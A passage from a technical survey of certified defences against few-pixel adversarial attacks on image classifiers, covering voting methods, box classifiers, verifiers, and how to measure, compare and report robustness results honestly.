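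The classifier abstains when the vote counts of the leading classes are too close to tell from the sample which class is ahead. On MNIST, it abstained on 0.45% of images with s = 45 and 5.65% with s = 5. Levine and Feizi count abstentions as errors in their reported accuracy.

An attack can also cause an abstention without violating the certificate. Suppose the winner's true share is 0.879 and an attacker with eight pixels lowers it to 0.501. The winner still has a majority of the exact vote, as the certificate guarantees, but 10,000 sampled votes are too few to reliably distinguish 0.501 from a tie. Each sampled prediction therefore has a failure probability separate from the certificate's.

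### Why a random sample is enough here

Ten thousand random copies can support a guarantee against all 3.4 × 10^18 sets of eight pixels, whereas 10,000 certified blocks couldn't rule out a single vulnerable set in an ordinary network. The copies are used only to estimate the winner's share on the unaltered image, a single average that 10,000 votes measure to within about one percentage point. The rest of the proof is a counting argument that covers every set of t pixels, because Δ is the same for all of them.

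This guarantee holds only because the classifier's output is the result of the vote. It doesn't carry over to a network that takes the whole image as input, even if the votes come from that same network.

For example, suppose the four-pixel network reads a, b, c and d from a 784-pixel image and ignores the other 780 pixels. Let M = 3.75, and let hiding a pixel mean setting it to 0. All four pixels start at 0, so every copy of the original image has a margin of 3.75 and the vote is unanimous. With s = 45, the vote is therefore robust to any 11 changed pixels. If c and d change, the network gives the wrong answer on the whole image, but the vote stays correct because only 0.3% of the copies show both pixels. Certifying the vote therefore gives no guarantee to anyone who then uses the network alone to save time.

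### The first results

Levine and Feizi mainly report the median certified budget, the largest t for which the method correctly classifies and certifies at least half the test images.

| Images | Visible pixels s | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Median certified budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 90.3 | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7 | 8 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4 | 6 |
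| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0 | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5 | 11 |

Showing the base classifier more pixels makes it more accurate, but also makes each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. On MNIST with s = 20, a unanimous vote would be safe against 26 changed pixels, but the votes are too divided to reach that. With s = 100, the votes agree more often, but even a unanimous vote would be safe against only five.

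ImageNet photographs allow larger budgets because 1,000 visible pixels are only 2% of the image. The most that any vote could certify at that setting is 34 pixels. Among the 61% of images that the method certified for the correct class, the median was 33, so at least half of them had votes that were more than 98% unanimous. The overall median is much lower because it includes the images that the classifier got wrong. (This test used only 400 images.)

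The voting classifiers are less accurate than ordinary networks, which reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet in the same comparison.

Levine and Feizi also tested their MNIST classifier with a black-box attack on 275 images. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The true median for the voting classifier probably lies between the certified 8 and the observed 31. The gap is there both because the certificate is conservative and because a single attack may not find the smallest change that works.

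Hiding pixels worked much better than replacing them with random values, a method Lee and colleagues proposed at about the same time. The median certified budget on MNIST was eight pixels with hiding and four with random replacement. With random replacement, the base classifier gets no indication of which pixels are genuine. For text, the difference can be much smaller. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested similar votes against attacks on the suffix of a prompt. Masking random tokens (words or parts of words) certified 6.57 changed tokens on average, and replacing them with random tokens certified 6.41.

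### Comparing the winner with its strongest rival

Requiring the winner to keep more than half the votes is stricter than necessary when the other votes are divided, because the winner only needs to stay ahead of each rival. Suppose the winner has 70% of the votes and no rival has more than 10%. The majority rule requires Δ to stay below 0.2, which certifies three pixels on MNIST with s = 45. At worst, the winner's share falls by Δ and a rival's rises by Δ, so the winner stays ahead if 0.7 − Δ exceeds 0.1 + Δ. This holds for any Δ below 0.3, which certifies six pixels.

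Levine and Feizi also stated the rival rule, but they used the majority rule in their experiments. The rival rule is harder to use because it needs reliable limits on every class's share at once. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) obtain these limits by dividing the failure probability equally among the classes. They tested the change on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 100,000 copies per image. For five changed pixels, certified accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

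They also tightened the formula slightly. The number of possible copies is finite, so each exact share must be a whole multiple of 1/C(v, s), and one can round the estimated limits to such multiples. They report that this made a negligible difference and that the gain came from the better estimates of the shares.

Their proof that the certificate is tight is more important for later work. For any budget larger than the certified one, some base classifier satisfies the same limits on the vote shares but allows an attack to succeed or force a tie. Further progress therefore requires better estimates, information about the base classifier, or a different kind of vote.

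Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) work on the first two in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. Randomised smoothing is the wider family of methods that classify many randomly altered copies of an input. They propose less conservative confidence intervals for these methods and use limits on how fast the classifier's output can change. Better intervals alone would help little in the MNIST example above, where sampling raises the required share only from 87.8% to about 88.4%.

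### Voting over fixed groups of pixels

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, remove the random sampling. Their method, feature partition aggregation (FPA), divides the pixels into T non-overlapping groups and trains a separate small network on each group. The T networks then vote.

A changed pixel belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to a rival reduces the winner's lead by two, so the certified budget is half the lead, rounded down. If the rival would win a tie, the lead is first reduced by one. For example, if 25 networks vote 20 to 3 for the winner over its strongest rival, changing any eight pixels cannot change the prediction. The guarantee has no failure probability because the method counts every vote. It also holds if the attacker altered the same pixels throughout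 the training images, because those pixels could have affected only the networks that use them.

Vote counting alone gives no advantage over randomised ablation. With 25 groups on CIFAR-10, altering eight pixels can change eight votes, or 32%. With random subsets of about the same size, the share of votes that can change, Δ, is 28%.

The layout of the groups matters much more. Random groups leave some networks with clusters of neighbouring pixels, which contain much the same information. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead form T groups by giving each network every Tth pixel, counting along the rows. With 25 groups and t = 8, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.5% to 53.0%. Randomised ablation with the certificate from Jia and colleagues reached at least 50% at the same budget, so FPA would have done worse than it with random groups. Regular spacing can also go wrong, since 28 groups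 on an image 28 pixels wide would give each network a single column.

The groups can also overlap, but altering one pixel may then change several votes, and computing the best certificate becomes NP-hard in general. In the experiments, overlap slightly improved random groups but rarely beat regular spacing on CIFAR-10.

A run-off can certify robustness to more changed pixels with the same networks. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, where each network votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose the first round gives cat 12 votes, dog 7 and bird 6, and that cat wins any tie. Cat leads by five, so the simple rule certifies two pixels. Now suppose the networks that voted for bird score cat above dog, and those that voted for dog score cat above bird. Cat then wins the run-off against dog by 18 to 7. An attacker would have to change six votes to reverse that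 result, or five to push cat out of the top two, so the run-off certifies four pixels.

### Using boxes instead of votes

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) criticise voting methods for being computationally heavy or complicated, and for ignoring how real images are distributed. The first criticism applies much more to randomised ablation than to FPA, which runs each small network only once. The second applies to both, since they compute certificates by counting pixels in the same way for any kind of image.

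Their theory concerns localised classes, meaning classes whose images nearly all lie in a small part of the space of possible images. They prove that if some classifier is robust to t changed pixels on most images, at least one class must be localised in a region with volume at most C·exp(−t²/n), where n is the number of pixel values and C ≥ 1 is a constant that depends on the classifier. Conversely, if the regions for different classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists.

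The first theorem implies little at the budgets considered here. For t = 8 on MNIST, exp(−t²/n) is 0.92, so the region could still fill most of the space. The classifier they built therefore supports their approach better than the theorem does.

This classifier, Box-NN, stores a collection of labelled boxes. Each box gives an interval for every pixel, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their intervals. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most one, which gives a simple certificate:

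1. Let d1 be the distance to the nearest box, and d2 the distance to the nearest box with a different label.
2. After t changes, the first distance is at most d1 + t and the second is at least d2 − t.
3. The label stays the same if d1 + t is less than d2 − t, so t must be less than (d2 − d1)/2.

For example, if d1 is 3 and d2 is 30, the image is safe against 13 changed pixels. The classifier is deterministic, and computing the distances requires no neural network.

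Pal and colleagues train Box-NN by placing small boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjusting the boxes by gradient descent. They report a median certified budget of 13 pixels on MNIST, compared with 12 for FPA with a run-off. They report 22 pixels on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 16 for the original randomised ablation.

The one-pixel lead on MNIST is uncertain. The theorem requires t to be strictly less than half the difference between the distances, but the paper's formula for certified accuracy also counts images where t equals half the difference, where a tie is possible. If the experiments used the formula as written, the true median could be 12.

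Box-NN also does worse than some of the voting classifiers when the attacker can change few or no pixels. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that suitable boxes are harder to learn for more complicated images, and their experiments include no colour photographs.

### Accuracy, certified budget and cost

Hammoudeh and Lowd reran both versions of randomised ablation alongside FPA. The table lists their results and the published figure for Box-NN. FPA uses a run-off in all its rows.

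| Images | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Median certified budget | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ablation, majority rule, s = 45 | 96.9 | 8 | up to 100,000 |
| MNIST | Ablation, rival rule, s = 25 | 93.1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| MNIST | FPA, 25 groups | 96.1 | 10 | 25 |
| MNIST | FPA, 60 groups | 87.2 | 12 | 60 |
| MNIST | Box-NN | not reported | 13 | none |
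| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, majority rule, s = 75 | 78.5 | 7 | up to 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ablation, rival rule, s = 15 | 64.7 | 10 | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPA, 40 groups | 75.0 | 10 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10 | FPA, 115 groups | 62.4 | 13 | 115 |

At a median budget of 10, FPA was 3 percentage points more accurate than randomised ablation on MNIST and 10 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was considerably lower at budgets of 12 and 13.

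FPA was also much faster than randomised ablation. On one consumer graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds using FPA with 115 groups and 5.4 seconds using randomised ablation. On MNIST, the times were 3 milliseconds and 0.7 seconds. Even the slower method takes little time compared with verifying an ordinary network. However, a voting classifier has to run its vote for every prediction, whereas an ordinary network runs once. FPA also requires training T networks. With 60 groups on MNIST or 115 on CIFAR-10, this took about ten times as long as training for randomised ablation, although separate machines could train the networks in parallel.

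For larger budgets, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 180 groups and certified 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 24 pixels. Randomised ablation certified 37.3% with the rival rule and 29.0% with the majority rule. But with 165 or 185 groups, FPA classified only 56 to 58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.4% for a single network that sees every pixel.

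## Measuring and reporting the result

FPA reports a certified accuracy of 41.6% for 24 changed pixels, but the other 58.4% of images aren't necessarily vulnerable. The classifier gets some of them wrong, attackers could break others, and the rest may be robust but lack a proof. Separating these cases requires attacks on the same classifier, with the same images and budget.

### From certified to attacked accuracy

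Deng and colleagues report enough to do this for a fully connected MNIST network that they call bfc1. They tested it on 100 images, and at t = 5 the results were as follows:

1. The network classified 99 images correctly.
2. Known attacks broke 31 of these, which left 68.
3. FocusBranch proved 47 of the 68 robust.
4. It ran out of time on the other 21.

Robust accuracy on these images therefore lies between 47% and 68%. The same calculation for the other budgets gives:

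| Budget t | Correct, no known attack | Proved robust | Undecided | Robust accuracy | Published verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | 91 | 0 | 91% | 100% |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 1 | 81 to 82% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 68 | 47 | 21 | 47 to 68% | 69.1% |
| 6 | 59 | 13 | 46 | 13 to 59% | 22.0% |

The 69.1% in the last column is 47 proofs divided by 68 images. The same 47 proofs cover 47% of all 100 images and 47.5% of the 99 classified correctly. Dividing by 68 is reasonable for judging a verifier, because it leaves out images known to be vulnerable, which no sound verifier can prove robust. It is a poor way to describe a network, because the rate rises whenever an attack breaks another undecided image. If a new attack broke ten of the 21 undecided images, the verified rate would rise to 81% with no new proofs.

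Verified rates can rank two networks in the wrong order. At t = 5, FocusBranch verified 67 of 67 candidates (100%) on one convolutional MNIST network and 70 of 79 (88.6%) on a fully connected one. But the convolutional network's robust accuracy is exactly 67%, and the fully connected network's is at least 70%.

When two networks' ranges overlap, the results don't show which network is more robust. It is also a mistake to compare one network's certified accuracy with another's robust accuracy under attack, since the first is a lower bound and the second an upper bound.

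The range of 47 to 68% applies to those 100 images. If they were a random sample, exact 95% binomial confidence limits would widen it to about 37 to 77% for MNIST digits in general.

It helps to record the largest budget with a robustness proof and the smallest budget with a known attack for each image. For example, an image with a proof at t = 4 and an attack at t = 6 is undecided only at t = 5.

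Results from several attacks should also be combined image by image. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, GRS alone left 26.4% of images unbroken on the robust ImageNet transformer with 50 pixels, but only 23.4% survived both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack.

### Timeouts and averages

Certified accuracy depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. One of FocusBranch's eight proofs on the largest network took 52 minutes, so the count would have been seven under the half-hour limit used for the other networks.

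That one proof also raised FocusBranch's average time from 457 to 793 seconds, because the published averages include only the images that a tool verified. A tool can therefore improve its average by failing to verify hard images. Suppose a verifier proves ten images robust in 10 seconds each. A new version takes 5 seconds on each of those and proves ten more in 100 seconds each. The new version is better on every image, but its average rises from 10 to 52.5 seconds.

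This happened in the comparison on afc4, a small fully connected network, at t = 6:

| | FocusBranch | CoVerD with top-t bound |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, out of 61 | 49 (80.3%) | 19 (31.1%) |
| Average time on verified images | 53.5 s | 33.1 s |
| Average if each unsolved image counts as 1,800 s | 397 s | 1,250 s |

CoVerD looks faster in the second row because it verified mostly images that needed little time. The third row counts every unsolved image as taking the full time limit, which reverses the order. This average is still an underestimate, since an unsolved image would need more than the limit, and it depends on the chosen limit.

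Another remedy is to compare times only on the images that both tools verified. Deng and colleagues did this for their runs without parallel work. On afc4 at t = 6, FocusBranch averaged 299.7 seconds over its 34 verified images and CoVerD averaged 124.7 seconds over its 19, but on the images that both verified, FocusBranch was 6.7 times as fast. This figure is a geometric mean of the time ratios, so an image that takes twice as long and one that takes half as long cancel out. It leaves out the images that only one tool could verify, so a report should give the two counts with it. A plot of the number of images verified against the time allowed shows both the counts and the times.

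### Attacks that play by different rules

σ-zero is at a disadvantage in tests with a pixel budget because it counts changed numbers instead of changed pixels. Suppose the budget is t = 20 pixels and there are two possible attacks on a colour image. One changes one number in each of 21 pixels, and the other changes all three numbers in each of eight pixels, 24 in total. σ-zero favours the first because it changes fewer numbers, but only the second stays within the pixel budget.

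The program has a second disadvantage, which also applies to greyscale images. It looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, without a fixed budget. When the result is measured with a budget of t = 20 pixels, a 21-pixel attack counts as a failure, and shrinking an attack from 12 pixels to 8 does not improve the result.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran σ-zero without a budget and counted an attack as successful if it changed at most t pixels. On the standard CIFAR-10 network at t = 5, σ-zero left 26.7% of images unbroken, compared with 5.7% for sparse-AutoAttack. On one robust ImageNet network at t = 50, it left 6.9% unbroken, compared with 7.6% for sparse-AutoAttack. Testing σ-zero this way therefore doesn't always put it at a large disadvantage, but a low success rate in such a test doesn't show that it is a weak attack for its own purpose.

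An attack that minimises the change needs only one run to give a result for every budget. Deng and colleagues used σ-zero this way to find the smallest known attack on each MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image. An attack designed for exactly five pixels may still succeed on some of the 21 undecided images on bfc1. Running one on those images would take little compute and could narrow the range.

The permitted pixel values also have to match. A proof for all values between 0 and 1 covers the 256 shades of an ordinary image file, but an attack that needs a value between two shades may stop working when someone saves the image. Attacks that use only black and white, or the extreme colours, don't have this problem.

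### Comparing attacks fairly

GRS and Sparse-RS both had 10,000 steps in the main comparison, but GRS used three times as much computation because it needs gradients.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also compares GRS with the full ensemble at nearly equal compute. With 23,000 steps, the simpler version of GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in 8 of the 13 CIFAR-10 settings and significantly weaker in one. Two runs of 10,000 steps from different random starts took slightly less computation than the long run, and together left fewer images unbroken in 9 of the 13 settings. The paper has no matching test of Sparse-RS with 30,000 steps, so it doesn't show how much of GRS's lead over that attack comes from extra computation.

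Running time in seconds depends partly on the quality of the code. On one CIFAR-10 network, the official Sparse-RS program took 423 seconds per 1,000 images and GRS took 139, although Sparse-RS needs only a third as many forward-pass equivalents. This is why GRS was up to five times as fast as the ensemble in timed runs, although the expected factor from forward passes alone is only 2.3.

#### Tuning on the test images

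Choosing an attack's settings on the test images makes the comparison with other attacks unfair, because the best of several settings on a particular set of images is ahead partly by luck. The upper bound on robust accuracy still holds, because the altered images counted as successes are still misclassified.

On ImageNet, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared nine variants on 500 images and two networks, then evaluated the best one on 1,000 different images. The best variant had beaten the earlier version by 3.2 and 1.8 percentage points on the tuning images. Its lead on the new images was 2.3 and 2.8 points, and 0.9 to 1.6 points on three networks that weren't used to choose it, so the improvement was not just luck.

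Tuning a classifier on the test images is more serious, because it can inflate the robust accuracy itself. Choosing the number of visible pixels in randomised ablation by the certified accuracy on the test set has the same problem. This choice doesn't make each certificate less reliable, but the share of certified images may be lower on new data.

#### Testing differences on the same images

When two attacks run on the same images, McNemar's test compares them using only the images that exactly one attack breaks. Images that both attacks break, or that neither breaks, don't help decide which is stronger. If the attacks were equally strong, each image the test uses would be equally likely to have been broken by either one.

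On the standard ImageNet network with 100 pixels, GRS left nine of 1,000 images unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left three. Sparse-AutoAttack broke six images that GRS missed, and GRS broke none that sparse-AutoAttack missed. If each of these six images were equally likely to be broken by either attack alone, the same attack would break all six with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.031, so the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. With five images the probability would be 0.0625, which is not significant. An exact test that compared nine in 1,000 with three in 1,000, ignoring that both attacks were run on the same images, would give roughly 0.15.

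The test treats each attack's results as fixed, so it doesn't account for the attack's random choices. On the same network with 50 pixels, the ensemble was significantly stronger than only one of three GRS runs with different random seeds. Running many tests also produces false alarms. In 18 comparisons between equally strong attacks, we would expect up to about one significant difference by chance. Nine of the paper's 18 main settings showed significant differences, far more than chance would explain.

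The same calculation can compare verifiers, but the result needs more caution. In the runs without parallel work, FocusBranch verified 112 instances that the improved CoVerD missed, and CoVerD verified 32 that FocusBranch missed. These 144 instances aren't independent, because the same images appear on different networks and at different budgets.

### The networks behind the proofs

Verifiers have been tested on much smaller networks than attacks have. Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, the smallest with 384 neurons and all but one with fewer than 5,000. They describe the restriction to small networks as a limitation of FocusBranch. For the robust ImageNet transformer, these verifiers provide no usable lower bound at 50 pixels, so the range for that network runs from 0% to 23.4%. The narrow ranges for MNIST networks can't be used to infer where the transformer's true value lies between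 0% and 23.4%.

A network's training affects the result, as does its size. Five of the six fully connected networks were trained with a method meant to make few-pixel robustness provable, which so far works only for fully connected networks. At t = 5, FocusBranch verified 320 of 353 candidates (90.7%) on those five, compared with 69.1% on the sixth, bfc1, which lacked that training. The published average for fully connected networks, 87.2%, therefore depends on how many networks of each kind were tested.

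### Testing the verifier itself

Known attacks exposed the error in auto_LiRPA and are a good first test for any verifier. A fresh run of the network should first confirm that each attack is valid. If the verifier certifies the attacked image for the same budget, either the verifier or the attack program has an error, or the two programs use different networks or permitted changes.

#### Exhaustive search

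For t = 1, one can compare the verifier with a full search. A greyscale MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 255 other possible shades, so the search covers about 200,000 altered images. For t = 2, it covers about 20 billion, which would take 5.6 hours at a million images per second. A colour pixel has 16.8 million possible colours, so a full search on a CIFAR-10 image covers 17 billion images even for t = 1.

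If the search finds an attack on a certified image, the verifier is unsound. If the verifier finds an attack that the search missed, the attack may still be genuine, because a verifier that allows every value between 0 and 1 can use values between the shades that the search tried.

Tiny networks with known answers are also useful for testing verifiers. The four-pixel network has a lowest margin of M − 4 for t = 2. A verifier must not answer "robust" at M = 3.75, or at M = 4, where the lowest margin is zero and two classes tie. A complete verifier must also answer "robust" at M = 4.25.

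#### Planted attacks

At larger budgets a full search is impossible, but one can build a network with an attack that is known in advance and hard to find. SoundnessBench, the benchmark mentioned earlier, relies on hidden counterexamples of this kind. For few-pixel attacks, the four-pixel network suggests a simple construction:

1. Take a trained network and an image, and choose t pixels that are black in that image.
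2. Add a neuron that computes max(0, s − (t − 1)), where s is the sum of the chosen pixels' values.
3. Subtract W times this neuron's output from the score of the correct class.
4. Set all t pixels to white and run the original network. Choose W larger than the margin it gives.

When all t pixels are white, s equals t, the neuron outputs 1 and the margin falls below zero. If any of the chosen pixels stays black, s is at most t − 1 and the neuron outputs 0, so the addition has no effect on any other set of t pixels. Its slope at the original image is zero, so the gradient doesn't reveal it. If the original network was robust at t = 5, the new one has exactly one vulnerable set out of 2.4 × 10^12.

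A sound verifier may return "not robust" or "unknown" for this network, but never "robust". It is worth planting attacks in corner pixels, in several colour channels and at mid-range values, since a program that tests only extreme values would miss the mid-range attacks. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the program is sound. If a faulty covering leaves out one in a thousand pixel sets, a randomly planted attack has only a one in a thousand chance of exposing the fault, so the covering needs its own check.

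The exact solver is also worth testing, because the soundness theorem for FocusBranch assumes that this solver is sound. Deng and colleagues replaced it with another complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, on one small network at t = 3 to compare speed, and α,β-CROWN was ten times slower on average. Swapping solvers can also be used to look for cases where the two disagree.

#### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a calculated margin can be positive when the true one is negative. Take the margin

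0.5 − ((16,777,216 + a) − 16,777,216),

where a is a pixel that can rise from 0 to 1. At a = 1 the true margin is −0.5, so the pixel is vulnerable. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, however, 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded back to 16,777,216, and the calculated margin is 0.5. Performing the subtraction first, or using 64-bit numbers, gives the right answer. Trained networks rarely contain such large constants, but their long sums produce smaller errors of the same kind.

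A verifier can allow for floating-point error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it doesn't, certificates whose margin bound is barely above zero are worth recalculating at higher precision. In either case, a deployed version with weights rounded to 8 bits is a different network and needs its own proof.

### What to state

Every write-up should specify the network and how it was trained, the images, the budget t in pixels, the permitted values, the hardware and the software version. It should give results as counts, so that readers can choose their own denominator. The table lists what else to report for each method, with an example of a claim that the method's evidence supports. The second example is hypothetical, and the others use results from the experiments described above.

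| Method | What else to state | A correctly worded claim |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | The pixel score and when the attack recomputes it, the number of steps and restarts, the compute per image, and which images served for tuning | "GreedyPixel left 49.3% of 2,000 test images correctly classified with 20 changed pixels. At most 49.3% of these images are robust at t = 20." |
| Sampled subsets | The block size, the sampling rule, the number of blocks fixed in advance, all failures and timeouts, and the confidence level | "The verifier certified all 10,000 four-pixel sets drawn at random from this image. With 95% confidence, it would fail on at most 0.03% of all such sets. The image may still be vulnerable at t = 4." |
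| Voting | The number of visible pixels or groups, the number of copies, the failure probability per image, abstentions, and accuracy on unaltered images | "With 45 visible pixels, the voting classifier's median certified budget on MNIST is eight pixels. Each certificate has a failure probability of at most 5% and doesn't apply to the base network alone." |
| Full proof | The time limit, the numbers of misclassified, attacked, proved and undecided images, the exact solver, and the treatment of rounding | "Of 100 images, the verifier proved 47 robust to any change of five pixels. The network misclassified one, attacks broke 31, and 21 are undecided. Robust accuracy on these images is between 47% and 68%." |
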